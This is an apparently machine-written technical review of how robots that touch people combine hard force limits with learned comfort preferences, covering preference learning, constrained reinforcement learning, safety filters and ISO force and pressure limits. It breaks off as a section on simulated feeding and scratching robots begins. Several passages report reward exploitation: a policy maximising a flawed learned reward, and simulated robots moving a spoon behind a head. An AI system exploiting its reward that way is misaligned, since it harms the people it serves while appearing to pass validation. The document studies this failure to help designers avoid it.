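# Hard safety limits and learned comfort preferences in physical human-robot contact

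## Force limits, learned comfort and the ways to combine them

The field of physical human-robot contact covers robots that touch people on purpose or work close enough that touching is likely. Robots already share workspaces with people on factory floors, and research prototypes dress, wash, feed, massage and hug people or help them stand up. Engineers apply two kinds of requirement to this contact. A hard limit is a bound on force, pressure, speed or energy that the robot must not exceed in any task. A comfort preference is what a person likes or accepts in contact, inferred from their comparisons, ratings, corrections or spoken feedback.

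A force limit separates permitted contacts from forbidden ones but does not distinguish among the permitted ones. A learned comfort preference ranks contacts from better to worse, but the ranking alone does not set a point at which contact becomes unacceptable. A robot that touches people needs both, so its designer has to decide which takes priority when they conflict and how to enforce that priority.

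### Where comfort lies relative to the limit

The best-known limits are for collaborative factory robots and are based largely on the forces and pressures at which 100 healthy adults first felt pain. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) ask whether safety should mean only preventing injury or also avoiding pain and discomfort. The choice matters because comfortable contact is usually far below the pain limit.

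Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, describe a humanoid robot built for hugging, shaking hands and helping people out of chairs. They capped its force at an adjustable value between 5 and 15 newtons (N). Even if all 15 N went through a patch 0.5 cm by 0.5 cm, the pressure would be 60 N/cm², half the industrial pain-onset value for the chest. A real hug spreads the load over about 16 cm², so the same forces produce 3 to 9 kilopascals (kPa), less than 1% of that value. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) instead multiplies the published pain-onset force for each body region by 0.35 and uses the result as its working limit. The 0.35 factor is a chosen safety margin and is not based on comfort measurements.

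A firmer touch can also be more comfortable than a lighter one. In *Hold me or stroke me?*, a study of pleasant touch, a robot touched people's forearms at 0.05, 0.4 and 1.5 N. Participants rated the middle force most pleasant and the strongest least. These forces are tiny, but the pattern matters for everything below. Comfort rises with force, peaks and then falls, so someone who samples only forces below the peak will misjudge comfort above it.

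There is less evidence that people want contact beyond a limit. Lu and colleagues cite measurements in which children's strong hugs reached about 18 kPa, twice their robot's maximum but still far below the industrial pressure limits. So some people probably want more pressure than a cautious designer would allow, but this doesn't show that they want more than the pain limit. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports two thresholds for each of 29 body parts, the point where pain begins and the most a person will bear. A limit at pain onset rules out everything between them, and a person on a massage table may well want some of it.

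The force limit may also be wrong for the person. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* points out that the industrial values apply only to accidental contact and come from experiments on healthy adults. Researchers know little about how much force is acceptable in continuous, intended contact with patients. A caregiving robot that uses the industrial values therefore has a hard limit that nobody has validated for its users.

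### How a robot learns what is comfortable

The most common method uses pairwise comparisons. The robot wipes a forearm twice, at different forces, and the person picks the better wipe. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into a learned reward, a scoring function $r$ that gives every contact a number. It takes the probability that a person prefers contact $A$ to contact $B$ to be

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

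Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means finding the $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey about language models that use the same formula, stress that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions. This is awkward for a robot that touches people, because a reward fitted this way has no fixed zero and so no score below which a contact is intolerable.

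Ratings can supply the missing point. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) asked which of two behaviours was better and whether each was safe while tuning a four-legged robot. Their model places a threshold $\beta$ on the reward scale and treats a behaviour as probably unsafe when its reward falls below $\beta$. Both kinds of answer are noisy, so the threshold separates safe from unsafe behaviours only probabilistically.

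People can also teach by pushing. A conventional compliant controller behaves like a spring: the arm yields to a push and then returns to its old path. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes a method that takes the push as evidence that the robot had the wrong objective. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the tilt of a cup or the distance to a table. When a person pushes, the robot bends its planned path $\xi_R$ around the push to estimate the path $\xi_H$ that the person wanted. It then shifts the weights $\theta$ towards the difference between the two and plans again:

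$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big[\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a path and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In a study with ten participants and three household tasks, the learning robot performed better than the spring-like one and needed less effort and less time from the people correcting it. None of the three tasks concerned the comfort of touch. Contact force could serve as one more feature, but a correction can teach the robot only about features on its list.

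In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2024) do not use a predefined list of features. They train several neural networks to give the motion a person demonstrated, corrected or ranked first a higher score than slightly altered versions of it.

### From a learned reward to a policy

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, collects reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Trial and error during contact may be unsafe, which is one reason Mehta and Losey instead compute the robot's path from the learned reward by direct optimisation.

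Both routes push towards the highest score, even for behaviour that no person ever judged. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy can exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model, and describe the usual remedy in language models, an extra term that keeps the new policy close to a trusted older one. This term does not limit force, however. The failure to watch for is reward misidentification, in which a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well but still produces bad behaviour when a policy maximises it. This has happened with simulated feeding and scratching robots.

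The rest of this section uses a constructed example with invented numbers. People compare pairs of contacts between 5 and 20 N and tend to choose the firmer one. The reward fitted to their choices is $r(F)=0.2F$, where $F$ is the force in newtons. It predicts that 73% of people will choose the firmer of two contacts 5 N apart and that 95% will choose 20 N over 5 N. True comfort peaks at 25 N and then declines. Nobody felt a contact above 20 N, so the data don't show the decline, and a test on new comparisons from the same range would confirm the reward. The hard limit is 60 N, and with no limit in place, a robot that maximises this reward will press as hard as its motors allow.

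### Weighted penalties

The simplest way to bring in the limit is to subtract a penalty of $w$ for each newton above it:

$$R(F) = 0.2F - w\,\max(0,\;F-60).$$

| Force | Learned reward alone | With a penalty of 0.1 per N | With a penalty of 0.5 per N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 N (most comfortable) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 60 N (the limit) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 N | 20 | 16 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1, each newton above the limit still brings a net gain of 0.1, so training keeps raising the force past 60 N. Raising the penalty to 0.5 turns that gain into a loss of 0.3, so the best-scoring force is exactly 60 N. That force stays within the limit but is 35 N more than is comfortable for the person.

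The break-even weight is 0.2, the slope of the learned reward, and that slope partly reflects how consistently people answered. If 95% of them had chosen the firmer of two contacts 5 N apart, instead of 73%, the fitted slope would have been 0.6, and the penalty weight of 0.5 would also have failed, even though nobody's pain threshold had changed. Other rewards can outweigh the penalty too. With the weight at 0.5, going from 60 to 80 N lowers the net reward by 6 points, so a bonus of 7 for finishing the task sooner would make the firmer contact score higher.

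Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are usually the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They mainly criticize penalties on the whole quantity, and they exempt penalties on only the excess, like the one above. If the designer in the example instead penalizes every newton by $w$, the total is $(0.2-w)F$. Any weight below 0.2 gives maximum force, any weight above it gives no contact, and no weight makes the robot settle at 60 N.

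Their other objection applies to both kinds. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as raising the limit would, but it looks like routine tuning, and nobody has to state the force that the robot ends up applying. They accept penalties for soft preferences, where the designer wants a trade-off. Even a well-chosen penalty does not guarantee a person's protection at any given moment. It discourages high forces during training, but how far the finished policy avoids them must be measured.

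### Constrained reinforcement learning

A designer can instead keep the reward and the cost apart and put a bound on the cost. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write the standard problem as

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big]\le d,$$

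where $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, $\gamma$ discounts the future and $d$ is the bound. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the expected value, the average over everything that might happen under the policy.

The usual solution method replaces the fixed penalty weight with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{measured cost}-d)\big).$$

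While the cost exceeds the bound, the multiplier grows and the policy is penalized more heavily for the cost. When the cost is below the bound, the multiplier shrinks and the reward counts for more. The designer sets the bound in newtons instead of guessing a weight. In the example, the multiplier would hover around 0.2, the value that the designer of a fixed penalty had to find by hand. The multiplier can overshoot and oscillate, and Ramirez and colleagues needed a damped version of the update to reach the right answer on their hardest test problem.

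The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only the expected force. Suppose the bound is an average of 60 N. A policy that makes half its contacts at 20 N and half at 100 N meets it exactly. The learned reward doesn't discourage this either, because the mixture earns an average of 12 points, the same as a steady 60 N. The gentle contacts don't help a person who receives a hard one. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as purely statistical, and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adds that even the optimal solution can satisfy the constraint while individual runs break the limit.

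A cost that counts only newtons above 60 works better. The mixture then has an average excess of 20 N, so a tight bound rules it out. But a bound of 1 N on the average excess still allows one contact in forty at 100 N, and only a bound of zero excludes every violation. Some researchers therefore impose the limit at each time step, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A single multiplier for the whole task is then not enough, because the right weight differs from state to state.

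### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safety filter, which many engineers call a shield, sits between the policy and the motors and changes or replaces any command that would break a limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three main types. Predictive filters simulate the next moments before passing a command on. Reachability filters use a set, calculated in advance, of every state from which the robot can still stay safe. The third type uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is non-negative wherever the state is safe.

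For the 60 N limit, a natural choice is $h = 60 - F$. The filter passes the policy's command if it satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. (Kushwaha and Biron use the opposite sign for $h$, which reverses the inequality.) With $\alpha$ equal to 2 per second, the force may climb by at most 20 N per second when it stands at 50 N, by 2 N per second at 59 N, and not at all at 60 N. The robot slows as it nears the limit and has no need to slam to a halt there. A smaller $\alpha$ makes it slow down earlier, which gives designers a margin to adjust separately from the limit.

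Where its assumptions hold, a filter gives the guarantee that the previous two arrangements lack, because it covers every moment of every contact. It works both during and after training, however bad the learned reward is. Oh and colleagues also prove that this protection need not reduce performance. If the filter intervenes only when a command would lead out of the largest possible safe region, a policy trained to the optimum behind it does as well in the long run as the best policy that is safe by itself. The proof assumes that such a perfect filter exists, that training starts from safe states and that the environment's rules do not change over time.

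The theorem calls for caution when the environment is a person, because it defines performance as the reward that the policy received in training. In the example, that reward is the mistaken 0.2 per newton, so the optimal filtered robot presses at 60 N, just as it did with the penalty of 0.5. The theorem does not bound the gap between 60 N and 25 N.

The assumptions are also harder to meet in contact than in free motion. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that the governing equations switch abruptly as a robot passes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding, so a single barrier function often becomes invalid at the transitions. People also move, and if someone leans into a robot arm already pressing at 59 N, the force passes 60 N unless the filter senses the change and backs the arm away in time.

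### Priority orders and limits that preferences can move

A strict priority order ranks the requirements and considers a lower one only when choosing among actions that satisfy all those above it. Unlike a weighted sum, it never allows a gain in comfort or speed to justify exceeding the force limit. Lower requirements have weaker guarantees because the higher ones restrict which actions remain. In the example, putting the limit first and the learned reward second gives 60 N again. The result improves if the designer ranks a comfort threshold between the two, set at the force above which this person is uncomfortable on this part of the body. With a threshold of 30 N, the robot uses the learned reward to choose only among forces up to 30 N.

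*PrioriTouch* (2025), a system for robot arms that touch people along the arm's whole length, gives its simulated users both comfort thresholds and a safety limit. Each body part has its own comfort threshold and priority. When several parts exceed their thresholds at once, the simulated user complains about the one with the highest priority, unless the force on another part has passed the safety limit. The researchers set that limit by hand, at the same value for every user.

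In the last arrangement, feedback changes the limit itself, or the margin that the robot keeps from it. Cosner and colleagues used a four-legged robot whose controller contained a barrier-function filter with several adjustable parameters, some of which set how much error in sensing and motion the filter allowed for. Worst-case values for all of them would have made the robot extremely cautious, so the comparisons and the safe-or-unsafe labels guided the search for better ones. The search avoids settings that it predicts a person would call unsafe, but it is not guaranteed to avoid every unsafe setting. Cosner and colleagues consider this acceptable because an unsafe label in their experiments meant undesirable, not catastrophic. Using the same method on a robot that presses on someone's chest would need a different justification.

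In the example, only this arrangement can correct the reward's mistake without a comfort threshold known in advance. The robot starts at 60 N, the person objects, and the working limit comes down. If the person rejects 35 N and accepts 30 N, the force settles at about 30 N, close to the true optimum, although the learned reward is as wrong as before. However, the filter now enforces whatever limit the feedback produces. Someone with reduced sensation might accept 70 N, and an unrestricted limit would rise to match. A designer can prevent this by fixing an outer limit at 60 N and letting feedback move the working limit only below it. The outer limit then holds whatever the person reports, even if they would be comfortable and safe with more force.

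## Collaborative factory robots: the force and pressure limits of ISO 10218-2

The limits for collaborative factory robots are in Annex M of ISO 10218-2, the International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). The numbers are older than this document and began with Germany's statutory accident insurers, who needed to know how hard a robot could bump or squeeze a worker before the contact became unacceptable.

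### From injury data and pain tests to Annex M

*Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the insurers' umbrella organisation DGUV, describes how the limits were developed. DGUV's research institute first searched published injury data for limits and included them in recommendations for robot workplaces in 2009. DGUV then worked with the University of Mainz to measure pain thresholds directly. The Mainz researchers slowly pressed a 14 mm square probe with rounded edges against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until the pressure became painful. In 2016 ISO adopted limits from both sources in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried the limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2 in 2025.

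Only the pressure limits come from the Mainz tests. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) contains the full table, with notes on the origin of each column. To set the force limits, the insurers' institute reviewed 180 publications and chose values at the onset of injuries too slight for grade 1, the mildest on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The 140 N force limit for the hand is therefore an estimate from injury literature.

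The pressure limits are also higher than the term "pain onset" suggests. DGUV set each one at the third quartile of the Mainz results, so three quarters of the participants had already felt pain at a lower pressure. A robot that presses exactly at the limit will therefore hurt most people slightly.

A contact has to stay within both limits. The pressure limit matters most for edges and corners, which concentrate a small force on a small patch of skin. Broad or padded surfaces may produce negligible pressure but can still push hard enough to overload deeper tissue or knock someone over, so the force limit matters most for them. On the back of the hand, the pressure limit is about 190 N/cm² and the force limit is 140 N. A load spread evenly over 0.5 cm² reaches the pressure limit at 95 N, while one spread evenly over 2 cm² reaches the force limit first, at a pressure of 70 N/cm².

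Zanella and colleagues treat the forces listed in the table as values for a contact area of at most 1 cm² and conclude that doubling the area would double the permissible force and speed. This doesn't fit DGUV's notes, which derive the forces from separate injury data and apply them especially to large and padded surfaces. According to DGUV, padding can correct excessive pressure but doesn't change the force limit.

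### Clamping, bumping and the word "collaborative"

ISO sets different limits for quasi-static contact, where the robot can clamp the body part against another object, and transient contact, where the body part is free to recoil. People tolerate more force in transient contacts, which last less than half a second, so ISO sets the transient limits at twice the quasi-static limits, except for the skull, forehead and face, where the two are equal. The factor of two comes from two older studies, and DGUV considers it conservative because the literature mostly supports larger factors.

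All these limits apply to a whole application, which includes the arm, the gripper, the workpiece and the program. The 2025 standard does not use the term "collaborative robot" because, as ISO explains, only the application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots gives the example of a force-limited robot that handles a knife. The arm could stay within every force limit and still cut someone. Zanella and colleagues warn that a company that believes its robot is safe by design may not add the protection that its particular task needs.

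The force and pressure limits are in an informative annex, which in ISO's terms means they are guidance. The main text contains the requirements for applications that limit power and force.

### From a force to a speed

An engineer can program the speed of an arm directly, but the force of a collision depends on what the arm hits. ISO uses a simple model to convert force limits into speed limits. In this model, a robot with effective mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ towards a stationary body part with effective mass $m_H$. Effective mass is the mass each presents along the direction of the collision. A spring of stiffness $k$ between them represents the soft tissue.

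The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is $v_* = m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. The kinetic energy that has disappeared by this moment is now in the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2-\tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds an energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, $F=v\sqrt{\mu k}$, and so the highest permissible speed:

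$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}.$$

Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, consider the speed limit too strict because ISO assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart, while real collisions are usually somewhere between elastic and inelastic. Zanella and colleagues show that the derivation doesn't need this assumption. The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any rebound, so whether the masses then bounce apart doesn't affect the peak.

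The inputs for the hand are consistent across sources. DGUV's table gives a quasi-static limit of 140 N and a factor of two for transient contact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the same 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, use the same stiffness and mass with a transient limit of 280 N.

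Suppose the robot's effective mass is 4 kg. The reduced mass is then $4\times0.6/4.6=0.52$ kg, and with the stiffness in newtons per metre,

$$v_{\max}=\frac{280}{\sqrt{75{,}000\times0.52}}\approx1.4\ \text{m/s}.$$

At this speed the robot has about 4 joules of kinetic energy, of which only 0.5 joules go into compressing the hand. Most of the rest stays in the moving arm, so the hand is safe only if it can keep moving out of the arm's way. In the model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact. That leaves the robot almost no time to react, so it must already be moving slowly enough to protect the hand before the collision.

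If this person finds anything above 35 N on the hand uncomfortable, the same formula gives a speed limit of about 0.18 m/s. Speed is proportional to force in this model, so a comfort threshold at one eighth of the hard limit reduces the allowed speed by seven eighths. That is a large loss for a robot that only brushes against people by accident, but a robot whose job is to touch the hand may lose very little time by slowing down just before contact.

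The same calculation for other parts of the body gives very different speeds:

| Body region | Quasi-static limit | Transient limit | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, 4 kg robot, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.23 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.93 m/s |
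| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg | 1.18 m/s |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.39 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.42 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.55 m/s |

The robot may approach a free hand faster than the chest, even though the hand is three times as stiff and has the same force limit, because the hand is light and moves when hit. ISO assigns the lower leg the mass of the whole body because a standing person's lower leg cannot move out of the way.

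### When the hand cannot move away

The 1.4 m/s figure assumes that the hand is free to move. If the hand lies flat on a table under the robot's arm, its effective mass is in practice infinite, and the reduced mass rises from 0.52 kg to the robot's full 4 kg. A collision at 1.4 m/s would then produce a force of about 775 N.

ISO's lower limit for quasi-static contact only partly accounts for a hand that cannot move. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the permissible force for clamping but keeps the same collision model, in which the hand can still recoil. For the 4 kg robot, that model and the 140 N limit give a permissible speed of 0.71 m/s. At that speed, an immobile hand would experience about 390 N. To keep the force at 140 N, the robot would have to approach at 0.26 m/s.

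Sources also disagree about which limit applies to brief clamping. Most modern arms detect a collision and back away, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. Kirschner and colleagues show that ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about this case. One pair of definitions depends on whether the body part can recoil, and a trapped hand cannot, so the contact is quasi-static. Another pair also includes how long the contact lasts, which makes it look transient. A white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria treats contacts of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards. When DGUV measures a clamping contact, it applies the transient limit to the first short peak and the quasi-static limit to the force that remains.

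The choice matters a great deal for the speed of the example robot:

| Reading of the rules for the hand | Force allowed | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transient contact, hand free to recoil | 280 N | 1.42 m/s |
| Quasi-static limit, but a model in which the hand recoils | 140 N | 0.71 m/s |
| Immobile hand, transient limit for the first peak | 280 N | 0.51 m/s |
| Immobile hand, quasi-static limit throughout | 140 N | 0.26 m/s |

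Kirschner and colleagues tested some of these readings on four commercial arms, which they drove into a fixed measuring device with the stiffness of a hand. The model with a free hand gave speed limits of 1.25 to 1.29 m/s. They did not test those speeds because they expected forces above 500 N, beyond the range of the device. The model with an immobile hand gave limits of 0.28 to 0.40 m/s and predicted a peak of 280 N. The measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 N and exceeded 280 N in five of the eight combinations of robot and position. For the back, the model mostly predicted more force than the device recorded. The formula can therefore underestimate the force on a hand even when the engineer makes the stricter assumption that the hand is immobile.

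Part of the error comes from the robot's effective mass. ISO approximates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, which gives 5.5 kg for an arm made by Franka Emika. The true value depends on the arm's posture and on the direction of the collision. Engineers can calculate it as

$$m_u=\big(u^{\mathsf T}\Lambda^{-1}(q)\,u\big)^{-1},$$

where $u$ is the direction, $q$ is the set of joint angles and $\Lambda$ describes the arm's inertia at the point of contact. For the Franka arm in Kirschner and colleagues' test this gave 2.9 kg, and the lower mass raised the permissible speed to 0.55 m/s. The measured force then rose to 347 N in one position and 413 N in the other. The more accurate mass made the prediction worse, probably because the model leaves out how quickly a robot senses the contact and how far it travels while braking.

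A better mass estimate also helps little when the robot hits a free hand. Halving the example robot's effective mass from 4 to 2 kg raises the speed limit for the hand by only 6%, because the reduced mass depends mostly on the light hand. For the chest, the limit rises by 38%. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond as if it were lighter, and in simulation it allowed higher speeds within the same contact limits. On a stiff hand, though, such a controller would have to act within the few milliseconds before the force peaks.

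Uncertainty about what the robot might hit reduces its permitted speed more. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka arm that cannot distinguish body parts and must treat every contact as a blow to the face. With ISO's mass estimate, it may move at 0.15 m/s, or at 0.10 m/s if clamping is possible. If the robot is known to be able to touch only a free arm or torso, and the calculation uses the direction-dependent mass, it may move more than ten times faster. At 0.15 m/s, the robot would hit a free hand with about 30 N, which happens to satisfy the 35 N comfort threshold in the example. A clamped hand would receive about 64 N even at 0.10 m/s, which exceeds that threshold.

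### How many people feel pain at the limit

ISO/TS 15066 states that its values will probably change in later editions. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, published by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues in 2022, reports the most direct test of the force limits. The team applied slow pinching and sudden impacts to 28 points on the bodies of 112 working-age adults, each of whom took only part of the tests. For pinching, an operator pushed a probe into the skin at 1 mm per second until the participant released it at the first slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg struck the same point repeatedly, a little faster each time. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they could not brace themselves. The team's physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow so close to important nerves might have unpredictable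 effects.

The researchers then fitted a curve that gives the share of people who feel pain at or below a force $y$:

$$P(y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\ln y-\beta_0-x\beta_1)/\alpha\big)}.$$

$\beta_0$ sets the position of the curve, and $\alpha$ sets how widely people differ. The term $x\beta_1$ shifts the curve according to the share of men in the group, for points where men and women differ. For pinching on the back of the hand, where the researchers found no clear difference between the sexes, $\beta_0$ is 4.67 and $\alpha$ is 0.28. With these values, 140 N is painful for about 73% of people, which is close to the third quartile that DGUV used for pressure. A force of 35 N is painful for about 2%, though a sample of 40 people is too small to estimate such a small share reliably. For an impact of 280 N on the same spot, the model gives about 81%.

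The old literature estimate holds up fairly well for the hand, but often not for other parts of the body. The next table compares ISO's force limits with the 75th percentile in the new study, for contact through a soft, round pad 30 mm wide. Where the sexes differ, the researchers assumed a workforce that is 70% male.

| Point on the body | ISO limit, clamped | Measured, pinching | ISO limit, impact | Measured, impact |
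|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of the hand | 140 N | 145 N | 280 N | 252 N |
| Palm | 140 N | 146 N | 280 N | 332 N |
| Shin | 130 N | 149 N | 260 N | 265 N |
| Forearm muscle | 160 N | 99 N | 320 N | 168 N |
| Breastbone | 140 N | 79 N | 280 N | 106 N |
| Lower back | 210 N | 109 N | 420 N | 184 N |
| Shoulder joint | 210 N | 63 N | 420 N | 102 N |
| Base of the neck | 150 N | 50 N | 300 N | 74 N |

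The gap is widest on the trunk and neck. At the shoulder joint, ISO permits an impact four times as strong as one that three quarters of people find painful, so the force limits for the trunk don't mark the point where pain begins. The comparison doesn't show that contacts within the ISO limits injure people, because it uses pain thresholds, while the older force limits were meant to mark the onset of injury. A hug or a supporting arm usually covers more than the pad's 7 cm², so the pain threshold for such contact may be higher.

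Differences between people matter as much as differences between body parts. For pinching on the breastbone, the fitted curve puts the median pain threshold at 37 N for women and 70 N for men. A single limit will be too high for many women or unnecessarily low for many men. Behrens and colleagues found sex differences at 14 of the 24 body locations they analysed.

The study also tested the factor of two between the clamping and impact limits. The average ratio was 1.8 for blunt contacts, with a range from 1.1 to 2.7, and 2.8 for the small square probe. Doubling the clamping limit for impacts is therefore cautious on average for pressure but slightly too high for force.

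Behrens and colleagues repeated the slow test on a control group of 11 people, using a probe identical to the one used in Mainz, and got a result for the palm that is hard to reconcile with the Mainz data. The 75th percentile was 59 N/cm², against 260 N/cm² in ISO's table. The group was small, but a gap this large more likely reflects differences in how the two laboratories measured peak pressure or instructed participants than chance alone.

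A Korean team led by Moon Young Park repeated the Mainz test with 90 men at 15 points, and Doyeon Han and colleagues published impact experiments in 2024. DGUV has submitted the German results to the standards committees for the next revision. The 2025 edition kept the 2016 limits, several of which newer data contradict.

### Measuring a contact

Because the formula can be wrong, a company that installs a robot usually has to measure the collision. An engineer mounts a device with a spring, a force sensor and a pressure-sensitive film where the body part would be, and lets the robot hit it. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (ISO/PAS 5672, 2023) specifies the test methods and the properties of the device. It covers pinching, crushing and impact. Under the standard, an engineer testing an impact on a body part that is free to recoil can either let the device move when the robot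 hits it or fix the device in place and convert the result.

Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) explain in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that ISO's spring stiffness values came from the same literature survey as the force limits and that nobody had verified them experimentally. Tissue stiffens as it is compressed, so one spring constant cannot describe it well. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining new force limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could endanger workers. Even in the simple spring model, a body part twice as stiff as assumed experiences 41% more force at the same speed. DGUV (2022) has published a method for converting the force measured with a standard spring into the force on the actual body part.

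Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes of testing to find a safe speed for one position and one body part. They estimate that three contact points and two body parts would take just over five hours. A company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the robot cell. This repetition is a problem for a robot that learns, because each update to its policy may change where and how it makes contact.

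DGUV allows engineers to rely on a force or speed limit during the test only if it is a recognised safety function. They must switch off all other limits or assume the worst case. A policy's learned gentleness therefore does not count in the test, and the certified part of the controller must keep contact within the force and pressure limits on its own. A limit learned from preferences would first have to qualify as a safety function, and EU law has separate rules for safety functions that learn.

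### What the limits do not cover

ISO wrote the 2025 standard for workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes medical use, healthcare, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and robots that lift or transport people. This leaves out almost every caregiving robot, though care and rehabilitation robots have separate standards. ISO/PAS 5672 also excludes consumer and medical robots, although it allows others to use its methods. It doesn't cover friction or shearing, which are central to washing skin or pulling a sleeve along an arm.

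Some of the factory rules would prevent care robots from doing tasks such as feeding and washing. DGUV tells companies to minimize contact between robots and people, to arrange the work so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, and to limit any remaining clamping to the arms and hands. But a feeding robot works at the mouth, and a bathing robot may have to wash a face.

The limits also account for duration only by separating short contact from sustained contact. In the pain tests, the load stopped as soon as the participant felt pain, so the tests did not measure what the same force does over ten minutes. Zanella and colleagues note that prolonged or repeated loading can strain tissue, joints and muscles in ways that existing standards do not address.

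The limits do not define comfort either. The researchers in Mainz and Magdeburg asked participants when pressure became painful, not which pressure felt pleasant or when it first became unwelcome. A designer can replace $F_{\max}$ in the speed formula with a comfort threshold, as in the 35 N example, but has to get that threshold from the person. The formula also covers only the first impact. Once the robot is resting on someone's hand, its speed is close to zero, and it could then press with 139 N without exceeding the force limit.

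## Feeding and scratching robots in simulation: when the learned reward was wrong

A robot can keep every contact within the ISO limits and still pursue the wrong goal. Designers who learn the goal from comparisons usually hold some comparisons back and check that the learned reward predicts them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that this check can miss reward misidentification in simulated care robots. The learned rewards predicted more than 90% of held-out preferences, yet one robot trained on them moved a spoon behind a patient's head and another flailed beside a patient's arm.

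### The experiment

Both care tasks run in Assistive Gym, a physics simulator for robots that help people. A robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth in one task and scratch an itch on a person's arm in the other. Each task has a hand-written "true" reward. The feeding reward combines the spoon's distance from the mouth, the size of the robot's movements, where the food ends up, and a comfort term that includes the force on the person. The scratching reward counts a stroke only if the tool touches the itch, has moved a minimum distance since the last contact, and presses with no more than a set force.

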